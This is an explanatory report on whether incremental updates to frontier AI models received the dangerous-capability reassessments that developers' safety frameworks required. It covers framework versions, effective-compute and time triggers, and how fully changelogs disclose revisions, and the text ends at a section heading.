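# Whether incremental updates to frontier AI models received the reassessment their developers' safety frameworks required

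## Incremental updates and what reassessment means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. After releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually train it further, sell cheaper versions of it, connect it to new tools and rewrite its standing instructions. An incremental update is a changed version of an existing model, issued as a point release, a new snapshot or a variant rather than as a new generation. A typical example is GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026 after releasing GPT-6.1 Sol in September.

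Many of these developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for and respond to capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. A framework may contain a reassessment trigger, a condition under which the developer must run its dangerous-capability tests again. Outsiders usually have little evidence of whether an update met that condition or whether the tests took place. The best-known dispute, over GPT-4.1 in 2025, began when OpenAI released the model without a safety document.

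### How a model changes after release

A model consists of weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of general data for weeks or months. In post-training, which covers all later training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for good outputs and negative feedback for bad ones. The developer then combines a model such as GPT-5 with other components, including a chat interface, content filters and web access, to make a system that people can use, such as ChatGPT.

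New post-training, a new snapshot and a distilled variant all produce new weights, while added tools and a changed system prompt do not. Any of these changes can alter what a user can do with the model, including dangerous things, so whether the weights are new is a poor guide to risk.

Further post-training can improve a model substantially and costs little compared with building a new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training cost. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability improvements once came mostly from bigger pre-training runs but now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. They add that capabilities can accumulate over successive rounds of training. A string of small updates may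 therefore amount to a big change, so it matters which earlier model a trigger uses as the baseline for measuring change. The baseline is often the last model that the developer fully assessed.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model's weights. Developers often offer a general name that points to whichever snapshot is current. When the developer redirects that name to a new snapshot, everyone who uses the name receives different weights without having changed anything themselves. A silent update is a switch that the developer does not announce when making it.

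Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The student has its own weights, so it is a different model from its teacher, however the developer markets it. Quantization also changes a model's weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. Some cheap or fast versions are made differently. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports that OpenAI trained two lower-priced models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with methods similar to those behind its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A faster option also need not be a separate model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a "fast mode" for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that produces output up to 2.5 times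 as fast at double the price.

Variants can also differ in their safeguards. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organizations, as having the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. That difference could matter more to someone trying to misuse the model than a round of training would.

Tools and scaffolding can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Tools let the model browse the web, for example, and scaffolding is the surrounding software that lets it plan, break a task into steps and carry them out. Davidson and colleagues compared these techniques with better prompting, methods for picking the best of several answers, and the generation of new training data. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training computation that would have produced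 the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. (Effective compute, which some triggers use, is a similar measure that combines added training computation and better algorithms into an equivalent multiple of computation.) The study's estimates date from 2023 and come from published results on ordinary benchmarks, not from new experiments or tests of dangerous skills. They show that large gains are possible without a new model, but they do not predict the gain from any particular tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), citing a review of 16 methods with similar figures, concluded that model release policy may need to anticipate such enhancements.

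The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's own words. Anthropic has documented what a small change to it can do. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained that the product had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
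- On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug, which made the model lose its earlier reasoning on every turn of certain sessions.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. On one evaluation this instruction cost two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 3% of their performance.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying weights stayed the same throughout. All three changes made the product worse at coding, so they are not evidence that dangerous capabilities increased. They do show that performance can change without any change to the weights. Whether such a change matters for safety depends on what users could already do. Lowering a default setting does not reduce the maximum capability available to users if they can turn the setting back up, as they could in Claude Code. Adding a new tool, or a higher effort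 setting than any before it, raises that maximum.

### Frameworks, thresholds, tests and cards

The framework quoted most often below is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It commits OpenAI to tracking three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework of this kind in 2025. They describe "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks, meaning that the developer will take certain precautions if a model proves to have a certain dangerous capability.

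The "if" in such a commitment is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each area, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes High as the level that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as the level that could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. One of the two ways to reach Critical is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. This wording matters for updates because it makes a model's tools part of what OpenAI has to measure.

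A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how close a model comes to a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI says it uses the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound, because better elicitation techniques keep appearing. An old test can therefore become out of date even when the model's weights have not changed.

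Evaluation scores alone do not settle whether a model has reached a capability level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its then unreleased model Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, but did not classify the model as Critical until September, in a post called *Path to Astra*.

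A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safety tests. In its safety framework, OpenAI refers readers to the system cards for its o1 model and for Operator, its web-browsing agent, for details of its evaluations. For a later version of a model, a developer may publish only an addendum, a short supplement to the earlier card.

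### Required, carried out, published

Public argument about an update tends to merge three questions that need separate answers because they require different evidence. The framework's text and the size of the change determine whether a reassessment was required. The developer's internal records show whether it carried one out, and public documents show whether it published the results.

OpenAI's framework requires every model within its scope to go through a set of tests before release. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. Employees may ask for a summary, subject to limits for sensitive material. The commitment to public disclosure, in a separate part of the document, covers only "major deployments", a term that OpenAI leaves undefined. OpenAI could therefore test a minor update in full, publish nothing and still comply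 with its framework.

Suppose a developer called Larch fully tested its model Larch 4 in January. Its framework requires it to retest any update that is significantly more capable and to publish a card for every major release. In May it ships Larch 4.1, which it considers a minor release.

| What happened | Required? | Carried out? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 4.1 is much better at hacking. Larch retests it and sends the results to an internal committee only. | Yes | Yes | No |
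| Larch 4.1 has a friendlier tone and no new abilities. Larch retests it anyway and prints the results in an addendum. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larch 4.1 is much better at hacking. Larch skips the tests and publishes a card that repeats the January results. | Yes | No | Yes, but only old results |
| Larch 4.1 has a friendlier tone and no new abilities. Larch does not test it and publishes nothing. | No | No | No |
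| Larch 4.1 is much better at hacking. Larch does not test it and publishes nothing. | Yes | No | No |

In three of these cases, an outsider sees the same thing, a new version without a card. Larch did all the testing it had promised in one case, had no duty to test in another, and broke its commitment only in the third. A missing card can prove that a developer broke a promise to publish, if its framework contained such a promise and the promise covered the release, but it does not prove that the developer skipped testing.

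A card also doesn't prove that a new test took place. If it doesn't state which version produced the January figures in the third case, readers could easily mistake them for results on Larch 4.1.

Bengio and colleagues found that external assessments of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks remain limited, in part because little information is public and there are no standardized external audits.

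### Why the pace of releases matters

Decisions about reassessment now come up every few weeks. Sullivan (2026), in the Arabic-language article *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, calculated that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to late September. OpenAI's interval lengthened slightly, from 46 days to 51. The interval between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company. Many of the releases were incremental updates that repackaged and often repriced earlier flagships. Amar Ujala (2026), in the Hindi-language report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, counted 12 models launched by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined between October 7 and November 18, or one every three and a half days, and 44 in the year to that point.

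In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave more frequent deployments as a reason for relying on "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests where a score fixed in advance indicates that a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, check the automated results. Every model within the framework's scope gets the automated tests, but a deep dive follows only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. An update can therefore receive the reassessment the framework requires without any human expert testing it.

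Automated tests are a sensible way to keep up with a fast schedule, but they detect only the problems they measure. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% loss. That was an ordinary quality problem in a coding product, but a narrow set of tests could miss a rise in dangerous capability in the same way.

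In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), however, OpenAI wrote that new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI was already rewriting its 2025 framework by then, having announced the revision in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

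## Which version of a framework applied on the release date

Developers revise their safety frameworks, sometimes several times a year, so an outsider checking whether a model update met a reassessment trigger must first find out which version was in force when the update came out. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 one day before version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so the earlier beta version applied to that release.

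### Versions and dates

The table lists the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Google DeepMind dates and the last column come from *Silent Revision* (2026), for which Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of these documents. A redline is a copy of the new text that shows every insertion and deletion.

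| Developer | Version | Date | How the developer explained the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Changelog |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | List on its website |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Redline |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Announcement post |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redline |
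| Anthropic | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Redline |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redline |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redline |
| OpenAI | Beta | December 18, 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | 2 | April 15, 2025 | Changelog of 12 items |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Announcement post |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Announcement post |
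| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Changelog |

Anthropic dates each version by the day it took effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) commits the company to publishing any new version by its effective date and recording what changed. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, and even a minor version can affect the rules for updates. According to Anthropic's version page (2026), version 3.3 changed the company's approach to "off-cycle updates", the risk analyses it publishes for individual models between its regular reports. Two models released a week apart in late May could therefore fall under different rules.

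OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, so its part of the table may need another row. It kept using the existing text in the meantime. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI dated September 1, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. Version 2 applies until OpenAI replaces it, so anyone judging a later release, such as GPT-6.2 Sol in November, needs to check first whether the new text has appeared.

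Zhu traced 41 commitments in the beta, and only nine of them reached version 2 without a material change. The two versions therefore differ more than a reader might infer from Constantin's (2026) report, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that most of the framework dates to December 2023.

Developers usually test a model in the weeks before its release. If a new version of the framework took effect during those weeks, the developer may have planned its tests around the old one. In that case, it is worth reading both versions and stating whether the finding depends on which one is used.

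### Two frameworks at one developer

Since May 28, 2026, OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It is also the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

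The two documents overlap. For example, the top cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework describes nearly the same abilities as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. But the newer Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training computation. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework uses for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI moved the related risk of persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

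The Frontier Governance Framework has its own provisions on changed models too. Further post-training that materially alters a model's capabilities is one of its examples of a reason to reassess a model under the EU rules. An update could thus call for a new assessment under one document and not under the other, and anyone who claims that OpenAI broke "its framework" needs to specify which one. (Microsoft's main safety framework is also called the Frontier Governance Framework, which adds to the scope for confusion.)

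Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. Zhu found four versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, dated December 19, 2025, and March 2, June 8 and July 24, 2026. Only the last was still on the portal where Anthropic hosts it.

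According to the changelog in that last version, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March. In June it revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. For a model released before July 24, an outsider can therefore tell that some thresholds were different, but would need a saved copy of the earlier version to know what they were.

### How much developers report about their revisions

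Zhu measured how far readers can rely on a changelog to find out what changed between two versions of a framework. The study covers 43 framework versions from 12 developers, including files that a developer replaced without assigning a new version number. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a given result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

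Four of the 12 pairs were revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, gave an incomplete indication of 134 and did not identify 118. An indication was incomplete if, for example, the developer said it had changed its safeguard requirements but not how. If incomplete indications count as silence, readers could not identify 64% of the changes (252 of 392). If they count as disclosure, the figure is 30% (118 of 392).

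The results for the three developers in the version table were as follows. The last column gives the share of changed existing commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
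| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of material changes to existing commitments loosened or removed something. Developers also added 173 entirely new commitments, and including those lowers the share to just under half.

They also tended to be less clear about weakened commitments than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, readers could not identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading (33% and 30%), so it comes almost entirely from vague descriptions rather than complete omissions.

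Readers had noticed the problem before Zhu measured it. When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete and that nobody should rely on it.

Redlines are much more dependable than prose accounts of changes. Anthropic described version 3.1 of its policy as two minor clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's prose accounts alone were not enough to identify two of them, one of which affects when a risk report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

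The study's percentages are less exact than they look. Claude, a model made by one of the developers under study, helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No human coded the data independently of Zhu, who designed the codebook and settled disputed cases.

The checks showed good agreement on whether a change was material but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On announcement, two other Claude models reached about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Grouping the changes by section of the document gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

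Even so, the changelogs omit many changes. Anyone can confirm this, because Zhu published the old and new wording of each commitment. The study does not show that developers meant to hide anything, and Zhu does not claim they did.

### Changes to triggers and thresholds

Zhu recorded 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, 60 of them in revisions that the developer had explained. Readers could not identify 60% of those 60 changes from the explanation on the strict reading and 18% on the lenient one, the lowest lenient rate of the study's nine categories. A reader can therefore usually tell from a changelog that something about a trigger has changed, but often has to compare the two versions to learn what.

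Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is the most important case for incremental updates. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but, according to Zhu, did not mention removing the fourfold trigger. The change was classed as an unannounced removal in Zhu's first round of coding and as a partly announced weakening after the re-examination. Both descriptions are defensible, which helps explain why the lenient rate moved so much.

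Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research, and its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" as the comparison and omits both the example and the word "can". Under that wording, a model meets the threshold only if someone has already used it to speed up progress that much, even if it was capable of doing so earlier.

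OpenAI added a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework under which models distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote covers many of the cheap variants that developers now sell, but OpenAI left it out of the changelog. The South Korean company Naver was more open about dropping its promise to evaluate its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It announced in a July 2026 press release that it had replaced its performance-based criterion.

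### How to establish the text

The following steps are usually enough to settle which text applied:

1. Find the latest version dated on or before the release, using the developer's version page or changelog. A gap in the numbering does not prove that a version is missing.
2. Download the document itself. Anthropic keeps old versions as separate files, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If a developer has withdrawn or replaced a file, look for the last copy that the Internet Archive saved before the release.
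3. Compute the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the one in Zhu's public list of framework files.
4. Compare the passage on reassessment with the same passage in the neighbouring versions. Use a redline if there is one and treat a changelog only as a guide.
5. Record the version, date, source and hash together with the finding, so that others can check it against the same text.

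The hash matters because a version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file under the same address or version label. Most of the differences were trivial. For example, OpenAI's June 2025 file differs from the original version 2 only in typography and a duplicated passage. But when Meta replaced its version 1.1 in early 2025, it made two material changes. It narrowed the framework to models that exceed the frontier, leaving out those that only match it, and changed the condition under which it would withhold a model. Anyone judging a Meta release from those months needs to know which text of version 1.1 was online on the release date.

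A different hash is a reason to compare the texts, but it is not evidence that a rule changed, especially on web pages. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, detected a new hash for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page in August 2026. The only difference was a link to another article.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Outsiders can use such a log to find changes that a developer's own page omits. Zhu used these trackers to find possible versions but always confirmed them against the developer's files and announcements or archived copies.

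For a very recent release, the version of the framework that applied may not be public yet. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the change, and OpenAI allows itself the same period for the changelog of its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the EU code, developers send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but this does not make the update public. It therefore makes sense to check again a month after the release before settling on a version. Even then, Zhu points out that neither California's rules nor the EU's require the developer to list every commitment it changed.

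## Triggers set by effective compute and elapsed time

The early safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set numerical triggers for repeating dangerous-capability tests. The main trigger was an increase in effective compute by a set multiple, and two of the three developers also set a time limit. All three adopted these triggers between September 2023 and May 2024 and had dropped them by late February 2026. The triggers still apply to updates released while they were in force, which for Anthropic means more than two years of Claude models.

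The three sets of numbers are similar, probably because they have a common source. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces the idea of such policies to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic and Google both thanked METR, formerly called ARC Evals, for help with the first versions of their policies.

### The numbers and their dates

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required reassessment after every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a lower compute multiple, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* used a higher one. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the 4x multiple but extended the time interval to six months. Versions 2.1 (2025) and 2.2 repeated that wording.

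| Framework | Compute trigger | Time trigger | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Every 4x jump in effective compute, including during training | Every 3 months | September 19, 2023, to October 14, 2024 |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | 4x or more in effective compute, in risk-relevant domains | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, in calendar time | October 15, 2024, to February 23, 2026 |
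| OpenAI beta | More than 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | December 18, 2023, to April 14, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Every 6x in effective compute | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | May 17, 2024, to February 3, 2025 |

In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It gave a 2x increase in effective compute only as an example of when this would apply, so an update that gained less than 2x could still require new tests. The beta set no calendar interval for evaluations. It called for a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership and board, but did not require new tests for each report.

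Anthropic's triggers were the only ones that were both numerical and firm. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at the stated intervals. It aimed to have the whole framework in place by early 2025, and it replaced the text on February 4, 2025. The main text of *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) sets no compute multiple or number of months. Under that version, Google DeepMind intends to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that could show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The 6x interval may never have taken effect, so it would be hard to show that Google DeepMind broke it.

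### Why developers tested at intervals

A model can gain dangerous capabilities partway through training, but a serious evaluation takes time and usually involves fine-tuning the model first. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described its solution as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". A model could still pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. Version 1.0 therefore added a safety buffer, with tests designed to give early warning and a target margin of 6x in effective compute.

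Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D. A 6x buffer sets the tests' warning threshold at D/6. A model just below that threshold passes, and its next test comes no later than when its effective compute has grown 4x, to about two-thirds of D. Effective compute can then grow another 1.5x before reaching D, so training can continue while the tests run. Google used 6x for both the interval and the buffer, so a model that had only just passed could be close to D when its next test was due, leaving little or no allowance for the time that testing takes.

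Anthropic suggested in 2023 that models at higher risk levels might need testing at every 2x increase in effective compute, but later versions of its policy stayed at 4x. Version 2.0 removed the 6x buffer because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Instead, staff were to forecast informally how far test results would improve before the next full round of testing. From then on, the policy contained no argument that 4x was a safe distance between tests. If a model came out just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than 4x.

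### How to calculate effective compute

Anthropic first defined effective compute as roughly the computation it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a model trained with it counts as having used twice as much computation as it actually did. Gains of different kinds multiply, so in Anthropic's example, from a footnote to version 3.4, 3x more computation and 3x better algorithms make a 9x increase.

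Version 2.0 defines effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase means the model improves on relevant tasks as much as it would if the developer had multiplied the baseline pretrained model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

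The definition relies on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors decrease as its training computation grows. Anthropic did not print a formula, but a common form is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

C is the training computation and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate E, A and the exponent a from a series of training runs.

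Multiplying the baseline's computation by K multiplies its reducible loss by K^(−a). A developer can also work backwards from a new model's loss. If the baseline has loss L₀ and the new model has loss L₁, then:

K = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/a)

With an exponent of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, a 4x gain in effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 6.7%, since 4^(−0.05) is about 0.933. OpenAI's 2x would lower it by 3.4% and Google's 6x by 8.6%. The result doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the improvement. If a model used only twice the baseline's computation but its reducible loss fell by 6.7%, it still counts as a 4x gain, with better algorithms supplying the other factor of two.

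Small differences in measurement greatly change the estimated increase in effective compute, because an exponent of 0.05 means raising the ratio to the 20th power. A measured drop of 6% works out at 3.4x and a drop of 7% at 4.3x, which are on opposite sides of Anthropic's trigger. The result also depends on the estimated exponent, since a 6.7% drop works out at 3.2x if the exponent is 0.06 and 5.7x if it is 0.04.

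Anthropic's policy did not settle which datasets, weights or fitted curve to use, so two careful teams at the company could reach different conclusions about an update near the threshold. Outsiders normally have none of these inputs and must estimate the gain in effective compute from rougher public signals.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Many incremental updates use the same pretrained model as the previous version and change only the post-training. Effective compute is a poor measure of such updates. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards other things, such as working code or a correct final answer. A model can become much better at a task while its loss stays the same or rises.

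Longer reasoning uses computation when someone runs the model, but C counts only the computation used in training. A higher reasoning limit can therefore improve the model's answers without changing the loss.

Task scores could replace loss, as in Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gains, most of which were above Anthropic's 4x threshold. But the method needs a reliable curve relating compute to scores on the task in question. If the baseline model fails almost every attempt to break into a protected network, its results give little indication of how much compute it would need to succeed.

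A single figure can also hide an uneven gain. Suppose an update makes a model 8x better at hacking and no better at biology. If the developer averages the two with equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the overall gain is 2.8x, which is below the trigger. OpenAI's beta was more cautious. Because capabilities improve at different rates, OpenAI applied its procedural commitments when any one risk category became more severe.

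It is unclear whether Anthropic's 4x trigger could apply to an update that changed only post-training. The main text of versions 2.0 to 2.2 describes a model that does notably better on "automated tests in risk-relevant domains", and a point release can do that. But a footnote defines the 4x as an improvement from a pretrained model. In another footnote, Anthropic described the search for an overall metric that includes fine-tuning and better elicitation as ongoing research.

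The narrower reading, based on the footnotes, fits the policy better. Anthropic used the six-month limit for post-training gains because it had no metric for them, and the limit would have been mostly redundant if the 4x trigger already covered those gains. On this reading, an update with an unchanged pretrained base counted as 1x, however much its capabilities had improved. Only the six-month limit or a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer could then lead to a full assessment.

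Version 1.0 was broader in principle because its definition of effective compute included improvements to fine-tuning techniques. But its example of how to measure the gain was loss on a test set, which has the weakness described above.

### The baseline and the accumulation of small updates

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic had to compare each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. The choice of baseline determines whether small updates add up. Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the earlier example, follows Anthropic's rule. It gives Larch 4 a comprehensive assessment and then releases five updates, each a 1.5x improvement on the one before.

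| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over Larch 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Larch 4.1 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Larch 4.2 | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| Larch 4.3 | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Larch 4.4 | 1.5x | 5.1x |
| Larch 4.5 | 1.5x | 7.6x |

The first three updates stay below 4x and the fourth crosses it, so Larch must do a comprehensive assessment of Larch 4.4, even though it was no bigger a step than the others. If the rule compared each model with the previous release, Larch could keep making 1.5x improvements indefinitely without reaching the trigger. With the same starting point, Larch 4.2 would be the first release to reach a 2x trigger, and Larch 4.5 would be the first to reach a 6x trigger.

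Once Larch has fully assessed Larch 4.4, that model becomes the new baseline, and Larch 4.5 counts as only 1.5x its effective compute. A brief preliminary check does not reset the baseline. Anyone following a series of updates therefore needs to know which version last had the full assessment, and version numbers don't show this.

The other frameworks did not specify a baseline. Anthropic's "every 4x jump" in version 1.0 and Google's "every 6x" make most sense as increases since the last evaluation, since an interval that restarted with each release would be pointless. OpenAI's "increase" could be measured from either the last evaluation or the last release, but the ambiguity mattered less because OpenAI also made a broader promise to catch any non-trivial change.

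Anthropic's rule also applied across its whole range of models. A cheap model could improve tenfold on its own predecessor and still be weaker than the last fully assessed flagship, so the 4x trigger would not apply. That is reasonable as long as the flagship's assessment was sound. The policy did not address the opposite case, where the last comprehensive assessment was of a cheap model. A literal reading would make that model the baseline for the next flagship, which would then cross 4x very easily.

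### The time trigger

Anthropic introduced the three-month interval to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It extended the interval to six months in version 2.0 because, according to its changelog, the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic had also missed one of its intervals.

Anthropic used elapsed time as a stand-in for improvements it could not measure. A footnote to version 2.0 describes these as a broad category that includes better prompting and agent scaffolding. Because such techniques also improve models already on sale, it made sense for preliminary assessments to cover existing models as well as new ones.

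The six months could therefore run out without Anthropic having released anything. Release dates alone won't reveal this kind of lapse, because the six months run from the last comprehensive assessment.

The policy measured six months' worth of improvements in calendar time, and others keep developing better prompts and scaffolding whether or not Anthropic is working on a given model. Anthropic's defense would therefore be weak if it argued that these improvements cannot accumulate when nobody has been improving the model.

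The policy did not specify whether the six months began with the testing, the company's decision or the release. For example, if Larch tested Larch 4 in the first three weeks of December, approved it on January 5 and released it on January 20, the limit would expire between early June and July 20, depending on the starting point. An outsider should call an assessment late only if it missed the latest plausible date.

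The speed of progress determined which trigger came first. At the illustrative rate of 9x a year in Anthropic's footnote, a 4x gain takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would expire first. If progress were twice as fast, or 81x a year, the 4x gain would take less than four months and the compute trigger would come first.

### What the triggers required

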